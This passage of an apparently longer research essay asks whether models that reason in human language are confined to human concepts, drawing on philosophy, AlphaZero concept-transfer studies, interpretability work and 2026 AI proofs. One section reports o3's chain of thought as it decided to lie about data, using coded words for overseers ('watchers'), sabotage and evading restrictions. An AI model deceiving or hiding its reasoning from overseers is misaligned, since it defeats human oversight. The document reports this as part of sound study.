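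McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* applies the idea to explanations. A type of mind is "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can't lead it to grasp that property. For example, people can understand what an electron is, but monkeys presumably can't. McGinn also imagines a mind that forms ideas only by copying what it perceives, as David Hume thought human minds do. It could never form the idea of an atom, so it could never explain anything that requires that idea, although it might notice that an explanation was needed. McGinn thinks people are in this position with consciousness, because some natural property of the brain produces it but we can't grasp what that property is.

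It is hard to tell a problem that humans can't solve from one they haven't solved yet. McGinn mentions that the philosopher John Locke believed the true science of matter would always be beyond us, and concedes that Locke now seems to have been wrong. McGinn also accepts that our long failure to explain consciousness doesn't prove that we can't.

Fodor, who argued that people think in an inner code, held a similar view. In *Ineffability and the Senses*, Levinson and Majid (2014) describe his "epistemic boundedness" as the view that the human cognitive system limits which hypotheses people can entertain. They take this to imply that some facts are unthinkable, though that follows only if at least one of the excluded hypotheses is true.

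Nagel, McGinn and Fodor all attribute the limit to the human mind, and a machine that learned human language wouldn't necessarily share it. The machine might form concepts in ways that people can't and then describe them in ordinary words. Similarly, a sighted person can tell a blind person which of two apples is red, and the blind person can use that information without having seen the colour.

Hofweber (2018), in *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, calls a fact ineffable if people couldn't think it or state it even with unlimited time and memory. One of Hofweber's arguments compares us to honeybees. A bee can represent where the nectar is, but not that there is an economic crisis in Greece. We can imagine creatures whose minds exceed ours as ours exceed a bee's, and they could presumably represent facts that we can't. Hofweber adds that human minds evolved to deal with stable, medium-sized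 objects, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if they could represent everything.

Hofweber proposes that a fact is beyond us in principle if an alien who understood it and had mastered our language still couldn't tell it to us. Lacking a name for something isn't a limit of this kind, because the alien could teach us one, just as we refer to Socrates with a name that other people passed down.

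Some thoughts might be inexpressible in any human language because they need a kind of sentence that those languages lack. For example, a language whose sentences could only give an object a property, like "the glass is broken", couldn't express "the glass broke because it fell". Human languages have a word for "because", but they may not have every kind of sentence needed to describe reality.

This distinction makes the concept argument harder to defend, because developers can easily give a model new words. The argument works only if there are facts whose form no human language can reproduce. Nobody could state such a fact, so the case that they exist has to rest on general considerations like the comparison with bees.

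Hofweber comes to doubt those considerations too, because they assume that facts are things that exist whether or not anyone could state them. If talk of "every fact" only generalises over what we could say, there can be no fact that we couldn't state. Hofweber thinks the reasons for this view are good but not conclusive.

### Why everything might be expressible

The philosopher Jerrold Katz proposed in the 1970s that every thought a person can have is the meaning of some sentence in every natural language, a principle he called effability. A language may lack a word, but its speakers can borrow one, define one or use a longer phrase, and grammar sets no maximum sentence length. The principle covers only human thoughts, so it leaves open whether another kind of mind could have thoughts that no human language can express.

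Donald Davidson tried to rule this out in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974). He argued that we can recognise a creature's noises as a language only by matching its sentences to the circumstances in which it holds them true, which already means translating many of them. If we could translate most of them, we could use those to make sense of the rest. Davidson therefore saw no clear meaning in the idea of concepts completely unlike ours.

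In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel objected that Davidson's argument confuses what exists with what we can recognise. People who never developed beyond the mental age of nine couldn't understand general relativity, and by Davidson's reasoning they could conclude that there was nothing to understand. The objection seems right, but Davidson's point about partial translation still applies to language models. A model trained on human text shares a great deal of our language, so if it developed a few concepts of its own, people could use the shared language to try to interpret them.

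The physicist David Deutsch goes further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), arguing that people are "universal explainers" who can understand anything that can be understood. Part of his argument is that a universal computer can run any program, and a person with enough time and paper could do the same by hand. Other minds might be faster or have better memories, but people can make up the difference with machines. If Deutsch is right, people can understand every concept that any achievement requires.

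But a person can run a program without understanding it. Someone could work through a chess program's arithmetic on paper and arrive at a brilliant move without knowing why it was good. Deutsch answers that people are universal because they can invent and criticise explanations, not just follow rules. Nobody has proved that this ability extends to every possible explanation, though, and a system can be universal in one domain but not in a larger one. For example, the ten digits are enough to write any whole number, but writing a half takes another symbol.

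### More properties than sentences

A mathematical argument seems to show that some thoughts cannot be expressed in any human language. English has finitely many words, and every sentence has a finite length, so one could list all possible sentences, shortest first and alphabetically within each length. Mathematicians call a collection that can be listed this way countable. The properties of whole numbers are not countable, because no list, even an infinite one, can include them all.

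To see why, suppose someone claims to have a complete list of these properties, which begins like this:

| Property | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | **no** | yes | no | yes |
| Greater than 2 | no | **no** | yes | yes |
| Prime | no | yes | **yes** | no |
| Square | yes | no | no | **yes** |

Reversing the answers on the diagonal gives a new property that 1 and 2 have but 3 and 4 don't. It differs from "even" at 1, from "greater than 2" at 2, and from every later property in the same way. So the list is incomplete, as is any other list of properties. There are more properties than sentences to express them. Hofweber gives a version of this argument using the real numbers, which include all endless decimals. For each real number, there is the fact that it is a real number, and there are too many such facts to list.

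The mathematics is correct, but it also applies to machines. A hidden state has a fixed number of bits, so it can take only finitely many values. Even a digital machine with unlimited time and memory has only countably many possible states. Nearly all properties of whole numbers are therefore inexpressible in vectors too. A machine could escape this limit only by using numbers with infinitely many exact digits, and noise would almost certainly prevent that in any physical device.

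A superintelligence would also have little use for the properties that human language can't express. Nearly all of them are infinite patterns of yes and no that follow no rule, so no finite mind could pick one out to think about it.

### Vectors, graphs and bigger vocabularies

Drexler (2021), in *Language for Intelligent Machines*, gives a different reason to think vectors can express more than words. Drexler proposes that machines write down what they know as graphs, or networks of links, with a vector at each point. Vectors can stand for any word as well as things that have no word, and graphs can represent the grammar of any sentence as well as structures that no grammar allows. Drexler therefore calls vectors and graphs "strictly more expressive" than words and syntax, and concludes that a language made of them can be strictly more expressive than natural language.

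A single vector can record things that no single word can, such as the shape of a particular face. But people and models also write sentences, which can list a vector's numbers or all the links in a graph. Drexler notes that machines could store vectors compactly by choosing them from a fixed set and recording only each one's number in that set, which would amount to a very large vocabulary.

The advantage of vectors and graphs is that they are compact and easy for a network to compute with. Drexler recognises that showing they would do much better in practice takes a longer argument. A person would learn nothing from reading a vector written out as a long list of numbers, but that is a limit on the reader, since a trained model could recover the vector from the list.

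The number of concepts may matter more than their form. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, Wolfram estimates that human languages tend to have about 30,000 common words, while today's neural networks can easily contain millions of "emergent concepts". These are clusters of similar activity inside the network, and most have no existing word. He also finds that only a few of the pictures an image generator can produce match familiar concepts. The vast majority lie in what he calls "interconcept space", where we could have concepts but don't.

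Wolfram leaves open whether the unnamed concepts are useful, since some may be by-products of how one network compresses its data. A useful concept lets us predict something without simulating every detail. A bigger brain could hold more such concepts. Its language might have more words and simpler grammar, because single words could replace whole phrases.

Technical jargon already works this way. It takes longer to learn than ordinary language but doesn't require a new kind of mind. Wolfram also reports that most of the higher abstractions don't feel "structurally different" once one understands them. This is one person's impression, and it can only cover abstractions that a person has managed to understand.

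### What people can write but can't take in

People can express many things that they can't grasp. Hofweber's example is the distance between every pair of grains of sand on Earth. With about 10^24 grains, there are about 5 × 10^47 distances. Each would fit in a short sentence, but nobody could hold the whole list in mind. Hofweber doesn't count the list as ineffable in the deeper sense, because a person would need only more time and memory to represent it.

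The same can happen with a proof. A proof a billion lines long would take almost 32 years to read at one line per second without a break. In 2016, the computer scientists Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek published a proof that took up 200 terabytes. It shows that if every whole number from 1 to 7,825 is coloured either red or blue, some three numbers with a² + b² = c² will have the same colour. Each step is a simple statement about which numbers are red and which are blue. A computer checked the steps, but no person can follow the whole argument.

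A single concept can be beyond human understanding for the same reason. Suppose the shortest definition of some useful property of proteins were a million words long. Even if every word were ordinary, no person could keep enough of the definition in mind to understand it, though a model with enough memory could write and apply it.

Human language can therefore express concepts that humans can't grasp, contrary to what the concept argument assumes. Language limits at most the pieces, and a mind with far more memory than ours could combine familiar pieces into concepts that we can't take in. To reason with those concepts in text, a model also needs short names for them, because it can't write a million words every time.

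### How a language acquires new concepts

People name a concept to avoid repeating its long definition, then use that name in further definitions. Mathematics has grown this way for centuries. Complex numbers are a good example because mathematicians used them long before they understood them.

In the 16th century, Italian mathematicians found a formula for solving equations such as

x³ = 15x + 4

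One solution is 4, since 64 = 60 + 4. But the formula gives

x = ∛(2 + √−121) + ∛(2 − √−121)

This looked like nonsense, because no known number had a negative square. In 1572, Rafael Bombelli treated √−1 as if it were an ordinary number and worked out that (2 + √−1)³ = 2 + √−121, so the first cube root is 2 + √−1 and the second is 2 − √−1. Their sum is 4, because the √−1 terms cancel.

Bombelli could calculate with √−1 without being able to say what it was. In the 1830s, William Rowan Hamilton defined complex numbers using only ordinary ones. A complex number is a pair (a, b), and pairs multiply by the rule

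(a, b) × (c, d) = (ac − bd, ad + bc)

Multiplying the pair (0, 1) by itself gives (−1, 0), which plays the role of −1, so (0, 1) is the missing square root. Anyone who can add, subtract and multiply can follow this definition. The language of Bombelli's time could therefore have expressed the concept, although nobody had yet thought of it.

Hofweber illustrates the opposite possibility by imagining that the integers (the positive and negative whole numbers and zero) could think, but knew only addition, subtraction and multiplication. These operations always turn integers into integers, so the integers would never come across a half and might conclude that only integers existed. Human thought could be closed in the same way. Everything we could describe would have causes and explanations that we could also describe, and we would never notice anything we couldn't describe.

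However, the integers in this story are stuck partly because Hofweber gives them a very poor language, with no variables and no words for "every" or "some". In a richer language they could define a half as the pair (1, 2), much as Hamilton defined complex numbers. Human languages have these resources and may lack others, but starting with few concepts doesn't by itself prevent a mind from reaching new ones.

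Even if some facts are beyond human thought, Hofweber thinks this hardly affects ordinary questions. When we can ask what caused something, we can generally also state the answer, whether or not we know it's right. Missing those facts would mainly leave us wrong about reality as a whole, for instance about whether everything is material. Much of what people want from a superintelligence is answers to ordinary questions, such as which drug would cure a disease, so it's doubtful that many important achievements depend on inexpressible facts.

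A defender of the concept argument could reply with the cubic equation. The equation and its solution contain only familiar numbers, but the formula for solving it uses unfamiliar ones. Similarly, a machine might need an inexpressible concept to find a drug that people could easily describe. But Bombelli's method also shows that a reasoner can cope by introducing a symbol, adopting rules for using it and checking the result, even if nobody can yet explain what the symbol means.

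### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became far stronger than any person. According to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, researchers could still recover many human chess concepts from its network's activity. The game itself apparently leads very different players to some of the same ideas.

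The overlap may be smaller in the layers closest to the final decision. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in deeper ones. They describe the deeper representations as alien. But the network may have already used the human concepts by then and no longer need to store them.

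Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked. They represented each concept as a vector v in one layer of the network. To find it, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with a worse line that it had considered. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the layer's activity at the same point in the two lines, the vector has to satisfy

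v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every point. The dot product measures how strongly the concept is present, so the better line always has at least as much of it. Many vectors meet these conditions, and the researchers chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, ignoring signs. This makes most of the entries zero and leaves out irrelevant information.

They then applied two filters, which left fewer than 2% of the candidates. The first kept only concepts that another AI could learn. An early version of AlphaZero, which usually disagreed with the final version about the best move in the relevant positions, studied some examples and then had to find the right moves in new ones. The second filter kept only novel concepts, meaning those whose vectors the researchers could reconstruct more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from games between people.

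Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. They first solved a set of puzzles on their own, then saw AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts, all without being told what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
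| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined success rate rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to a different square, inviting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then moved it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's defences enough for White to give up its queen a few moves later and still come out ahead. Schut and colleagues could explain this plan in words, but they found it much harder to say what the puzzles illustrating a single concept had in common. They suggest that a truly new concept may need a new term.

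The gains could have other causes. The later puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may have learned to look for moves that seem unnatural. No comparison group studied unrelated puzzles, and four people are a very small sample. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. They had selected the concepts for being teachable, so they couldn't have found one that no person could learn.

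Even so, the study gives some evidence that people can learn a machine's concept before anyone has put it into words. The lessons consisted of positions and moves, which players write in letters and numbers, so text can convey a concept through examples even when nobody can define it. A model that reasons in text could do the same in its chain of thought by writing down two or three examples and generalising from them in later passes.

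### New words for language models

A developer can also give a concept its own word. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added new tokens to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model. They put each token into requests of the form "Give me a ... answer" and showed the model 2,100 examples of the kind of answer they wanted, such as flattering or deliberately wrong ones. Training changed only the new token's vector.

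They then asked the model what the new words meant. They had never given it a definition, but it defined the word for wrong answers as "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". To test such explanations, they asked the model a series of questions about each word, had a stronger model summarise the replies in a paragraph, and put that paragraph in the request instead of the new word. They also tried single English words the model had offered as synonyms.

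The table shows how far each method moved the model from its normal behaviour (0%) to that of the training examples (100%).

| Type of answer | New word | Paragraph | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Using "like" very often | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average for all seven types | 92% | 83% | 39% |

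A paragraph of ordinary English usually worked almost as well as the new word, while a single existing word usually didn't. Hewitt argues in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* that existing human languages aren't adequate for the increasingly complex concepts models learn, and that we need new words for them. These results support that view insofar as new words are more convenient, but they don't show that the concepts were inexpressible. Most of the concepts were easy to describe from the start.

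Some of the synonyms made sense only to machines, and Hewitt and colleagues call these "machine-only synonyms". In an early experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the token that produced single-sentence answers. The researchers thought this was a mistake until they tested it. When they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average response shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word had a similar effect on another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median response fell from 37 sentences to 4.

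A model that writes in English can therefore use a word in a sense that people don't know, as the agents in Baronchelli's account did with "red" and "green". This weakens the claim that human language restricts a model to human concepts. But the concept behind "lack" is an ordinary one that people would call brevity.

One of the new words came closer to a concept that people can't use. It meant an answer that Gemini, a stronger model, would rate as more probable than a reference answer. That definition fits in a sentence, but a person couldn't tell by reading an answer whether it qualified. With the new word, 67% of Gemma's answers qualified, compared with 28% when the researchers put five examples in the prompt instead. The word also worked in combination with others. When the researchers requested answers that were short, contained more numbers and were more probable to Gemini, the new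 words scored 0.48 out of 1 on a combined measure, compared with 0.39 for the examples.

Gemma could read these words but not write them, so it couldn't use them in its chain of thought. The models that Ramji and colleagues trained could both read and write invented symbols. A developer might combine the two methods by adding a token whenever a model repeatedly used a concept that took a paragraph to describe. The model would still write one symbol at a time from a finite list, but the list could grow as the model developed new concepts.

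## How far have models that reason in text already gone?

In 2026, AI systems that write out their reasoning solved several of the most famous open problems in mathematics. These results are evidence that reasoning in text doesn't put a low limit on what a machine can think, but only if the systems depended on what they wrote. Models can also do some reasoning inside each forward pass, without writing it out.

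### Three minutes without writing

To find out how much models can do without a chain of thought, Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, tested 14 models on 43 benchmarks. The models ranged from GPT-2, released in 2019, to GPT-5.5, released in 2026. Special prompts and restrictions on the output format stopped them from writing any reasoning before they answered. For each question, the researchers estimated how long a person would need with pencil, paper and a calculator. They then fitted a curve to each model's results:

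success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs to answer a question, and β is how steeply success falls as questions get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the length of question it answers correctly half the time.

GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled every 373 days since 2019. Ward and colleagues also measured each question's difficulty by the fewest reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an older OpenAI model, needed to solve it. By that measure, GPT-5.5's horizon was about 1,500 tokens, so it can do a fair amount of work in its hidden states that an earlier model had to write out.

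These figures are rough. Another AI model estimated the human times for many questions, and the doubling time could be anywhere from 167 to 691 days. Some questions also test memory more than reasoning. But reasoning models have little practice at answering immediately, so the test may underestimate what they can do.

With written reasoning, the strongest models of late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Models that don't write anything down would take about seven and a half years to get from three-minute tasks to eight-hour tasks, which are 160 times as long, if their task length doubled every 373 days. This isn't a like-for-like comparison, because software agents can also run their code and learn from the results. But the growth rates also suggest that written reasoning helps. Ward and colleagues cite a doubling time of 182 days for software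 tasks with written reasoning, and they attribute most of the progress since GPT-4 to reasoning that models write down.

According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* solves problems with fewer written steps than its predecessor, but it still seemed to have difficulty hiding the reasoning it needed for complex tasks. Models are getting better at solving short problems without written reasoning, but they still depend on it for long ones.

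### The words Claude doesn't write

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), researchers at Anthropic studied the reasoning that Claude does within a forward pass. They developed a tool called the Jacobian lens, which finds the words that a hidden state makes the model more likely to write, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer ℓ, they calculated

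J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

where h_ℓ is the hidden state at that layer and h_final is the last layer's hidden state at the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how much each number in the final state moves when someone slightly changes a number in the earlier state. The average covers 1,000 texts, so it reflects what a hidden state generally leads Claude to write and not its effect in one particular context. Multiplying a hidden state by J_ℓ gives a rough forecast of the final state, and the model's usual last step turns that into a score for every token. The older logit lens leaves out this correction and often gives unreadable results in the earlier layers.

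When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the part of the hidden state that represented "spider" with the part for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with one unspoken step, these swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

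Claude can also work through several steps without writing them down. As Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively deeper layers. In another test, Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while thinking about 3² − 2. Halfway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then "seven".

At any moment, only about 25 of these word directions are strongly active. Together they make up a part of the hidden state that the researchers call the J-space. It accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the hidden states, but this kind of reasoning seems to depend mostly on it. To check this, the researchers used a different method to find the full representation of unspoken steps such as "China", then split each representation into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as expected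 in 61% of trials. Swapping the outside part did so in 28%, which fell to 6% when the researchers prevented the change from spreading into the J-space.

Some tasks hardly use the J-space. In one experiment, Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while Claude read the question.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
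| Name a famous author in the passage's language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language (it contained a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

Claude clearly still detected that the text was in Spanish, since it kept writing in Spanish. It used the word "Spanish" only when it had to name the language or reason about it.

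These findings give some reason to doubt that reasoning in vectors would free a model from human concepts. Claude already reasons in vectors within each pass, and the flexible part of that reasoning is organised around words. A model that learned from human text and then fed its hidden states back as input might keep much of this organisation.

They also matter for the bandwidth argument. Listing the 25 active words would take about 25 tokens, while writing out every digit of a hidden state the size of Llama-3.1-8B's would take about 3,950. If the J-space holds most of what a model deliberately works with, text may lose less of the useful content than the raw numbers suggest. But the list would leave out how strongly each word is active, and the J-space's contents change from layer to layer.

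However, the lens can find only concepts that match a single token, and the researchers acknowledge that it gives an incomplete picture. The unspoken steps in their tests were things with names, such as animals and countries. If Claude used an unnamed concept in planning a proof, the tests could easily have missed it. The experiments show that words play a large part in Claude's silent reasoning, but they can't rule out that it also reasons with concepts that have no word.

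### Odd uses of ordinary words

The words models do write can also mislead a reader. In September 2025, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published part of the chain of thought that OpenAI's o3 wrote as it decided to lie about scientific data. It included phrases such as "glean disclaim disclaim" and "synergy customizing illusions".

Andresen reports in *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret* that readers have worked out what some of this vocabulary means. "Watchers" apparently means the people overseeing the model, "fudge" means sabotage, and "cunning" means getting round a restriction. Other words, including "illusions" and "overshadows", seem to change meaning with context, and nobody has managed to interpret some of the combinations.

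Andresen explains the drift by comparing it to the history of English. The Old English word *gesælig*, meaning roughly "blessed", took about a thousand years to become "silly". Change was slow because parents and children always had to understand each other. No one has to understand a chain of thought in this way, so if training rewards only the final answer, a word can take on whatever use happens to help the model.

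This plausibly explains why the meanings can drift, but it doesn't show that the new meanings make a model more capable. Andresen writes that the reasoning of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 became progressively easier to read, probably because OpenAI corrected the problem. Those models were also more capable than o3, so the strange vocabulary can't have been essential. The words that people have decoded stand for familiar ideas, like the "lack" that Gemma used for brevity.

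### 130 billion tokens about a fluid

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a fluid that starts out smooth could reach unlimited speed in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI proved that it can if a suitable smooth force acts on it. This settled one of the seven million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company found the proof. OpenAI used an internal model significantly more capable than Astra and ran many copies of it as agents, which could run code, search a stored copy of the internet and send messages to others in their group. Some groups tried to prove that the fluid always stays smooth, and others tried to prove that it doesn't.

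Nearly 100 agents first took about 50 hours to solve a related problem on the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's viscosity. OpenAI's researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution to build on. After groups of agents tried different approaches, the researchers used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. A group of about 10,000 agents found the solution about 88 hours after the first agents started. Astra then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

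The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, an average of 13 million each, and sent each other 2.7 million messages. They wrote about 48,000 tokens for every message sent, so most of the text was probably their own reasoning rather than messages. At Astra's public price of $50 per million output tokens, the tokens would have cost $6.5 million. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* likewise puts the cost of the computing power at millions of dollars.

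A system can make up for a narrow channel this way, by writing an enormous amount and sharing it among many copies. The result doesn't show that text was efficient. Agents that exchanged vectors instead of text might have needed far fewer steps, or might have failed, but nobody has run that comparison.

OpenAI's researchers also helped the agents by deciding which problems to pursue and when to combine the groups' ideas. They had started after hearing a rumour that turned out to be about work by the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw this work before it was published, though it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

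People can follow the main idea of the proof, which uses concepts that physicists already had. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches out like spaghetti. The vortex speeds up as it shrinks, but its total energy stays finite. Several terms in the equations grow without limit, but they cancel so precisely that the outside force remains smooth.

*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. The computer check still establishes the theorem, but a mathematician who studies the written version may be learning a different argument from the one the computer checked.

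### A construction nobody had thought of

The Unique Games Conjecture concerns puzzles in which you assign one of k colours to each of many points. Each rule links two points, and the colour of one allows exactly one colour for the other. If you can satisfy every rule, finding a solution is easy, because the colour of one point determines the colours of all points connected to it. Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that the puzzle becomes extremely hard if even a few rules have to fail. With enough colours, telling a puzzle in which you can satisfy 99% of the rules from one in which you can satisfy only 1% should be NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. He conjectured the same for any other percentages, however close to 100 and 0.

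On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof with a Lean version. The proof implies that for many practical optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is NP-hard. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for years on the conjecture it proves, said the proof uses a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's October 2026 post The Mathocalypse.

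Less is known about how the system found this proof than about the Navier–Stokes project. Torres cites a report that most of the 377 results OpenAI released that month came from a single prompt, but doesn't say whether this was one of them. If it was, people steered the system much less than in the Navier–Stokes project.

Moshkovitz's verdict rules out a simple version of the concept argument, because it shows that a model that learns from human writing can produce ideas that no person had written down. The new idea was still within human understanding, since a specialist could look at the construction and recognise what was new about it.

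### A proof that nobody has read

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, limits how far the number of primes can stray from a simple estimate. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, for example, and the hypothesis guarantees that the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million. It does this by placing all the relevant zeros of the zeta function (the points where it equals zero) on a single line.

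An unreleased version of Claude made partial progress in August 2026. Anthropic reports that a staff member had asked it to tackle the whole hypothesis. It failed, but it raised the known minimum share of these zeros that satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%.

On 20 November, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a full proof made with Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search, which began in an easier area of mathematics and moved to one where two ideas looked as if they might combine. Alpöge credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes that, unlike other recent AI results, this one seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the model. The proof is therefore better evidence of what a mathematician and a model can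 do together than of what the model could have done alone.

The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper to explain it. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two tools had confirmed that the theorem it proves is the standard statement of the hypothesis. Several independent programs had then checked the proof itself, including two with formal proofs that they can't accept an invalid one.

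Almost nobody understands the proof yet. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the length of a version in ordinary language at about 60,000 pages. Alpöge had earlier said more than 250,000, but later admitted that this was a joke. At ten pages a day, which is fast for difficult mathematics, reading 60,000 pages would take more than 16 years. Alpöge also published a short outline, but one expert told Quanta Magazine that it "reads like it was written by an insane person".

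The length may be due more to poor writing than to deep ideas. Alpöge said that most of the text was probably unnecessary. According to Torres, Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to distil the ideas, which assumes that they can. On a first look, the mathematician Terence Tao found that the proof draws on much of the Langlands programme, a large and well-established body of theory that connects number theory with other fields.

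In the previous section's terms, the proof is expressible in human notation, although people can't yet grasp it as a whole. The code's only direct dependency is Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems, so the definition of any new concept in the proof leads back to concepts people already had. It is difficult to find that definition among 17 million lines and to see why it is useful.

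Human authors can also write proofs that are hard for others to take in. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Another mathematician had already spent months on the draft, but within hours readers told Vakil of problems that AI models had helped them find.

### Problems that suit human notation

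There are many more results like these. AI helped to settle two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in about three months, whereas people working without it had settled only one in 26 years. OpenAI's October release also included a result on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. TechSpot reports that Tao called it the "biggest advance on the subject in 50 years" and predicted that people and AI together might prove the full hypothesis by 2050. Alpöge and Claude proved it in November. Their proof shows that AI can help with more than finding counterexamples, which can be a matter of searching through many cases. The Riemann hypothesis makes a claim about infinitely many zeros, so no search through cases could have proved it.

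This is strong evidence against a low limit on text reasoning. Specialists had failed to solve these problems for decades, and people had considered them important long before any machine could solve them, so nobody chose them to make AI look good.

Success in mathematics is weaker evidence against the concept argument, because mathematics suits human notation unusually well. A proof in a formal language such as Lean is by definition a finite string of that language's symbols, so it can't contain a concept that the notation can't express. Such a concept could matter only during the search for a proof, where it might lead a system to try steps it otherwise wouldn't. The systems did find proofs in these cases, but some of their search took place in hidden states and may have used concepts that nobody has named.

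All of these are also problems that people could state. If some questions need concepts that no human language can express, they won't be on anyone's list of open problems, so a system could solve every listed problem and we still wouldn't know whether it lacked those concepts.

The systems also may not all have reasoned in text in the same way. OpenAI's account of the Navier–Stokes project doesn't describe the model's architecture, and the model may use recurrent depth, as critics believe Astra does. But even a looped model has to write a token to bring its last result back to the first layer, so its success still counts in favour of text reasoning. That would change only if the model reasoned in long chains of continuous thoughts, and it would be strange for a system that did most of its reasoning that way to write 130 billion tokens.

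OpenAI published abridged chains of thought alongside the proofs of two of Astra's own results. The first shows that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 186 apart, improving on earlier limits of 246 and 240. The second improves a term, unchanged for more than 80 years, in a bound on unusually large gaps between primes. The abridged chains of thought can't show how much of the work happened between the tokens, but they let mathematicians compare the model's written reasoning with its final proofs.

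A different objection is that success in mathematics may not carry over to other fields. In their November 2026 essay The missing quadrant in responses to AI, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A computer can check a proof, but no program can reliably check whether a company's strategy is wise or whether a research question deserves ten years of work. If models remain much worse at such tasks, solving famous mathematical problems won't make them superintelligent.

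The gap could come from a limit on what words can express, but training is a more likely cause. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, which is easy to calculate when a program can check the answer. Mathematics can't separate the two explanations, because it has excellent notation and its answers are easy to check. A better test is a task that a program can check but that has no ready-made vocabulary. ARC-AGI-3 is close to this, since it puts a model into unfamiliar interactive environments that it must learn to navigate. Astra scored 99.9%, using a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, while its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. People can solve these environments too, so they don't require non-human concepts, but Astra's score suggests that models can master a task without inheriting a notation for it.

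People already handle many open-ended tasks in words. Executives argue about strategy in meetings, and scientists write grant proposals about which questions to pursue. When models do worse than people on such tasks, the reason can't be that human language lacks the concepts, because the people who do better use the same language.
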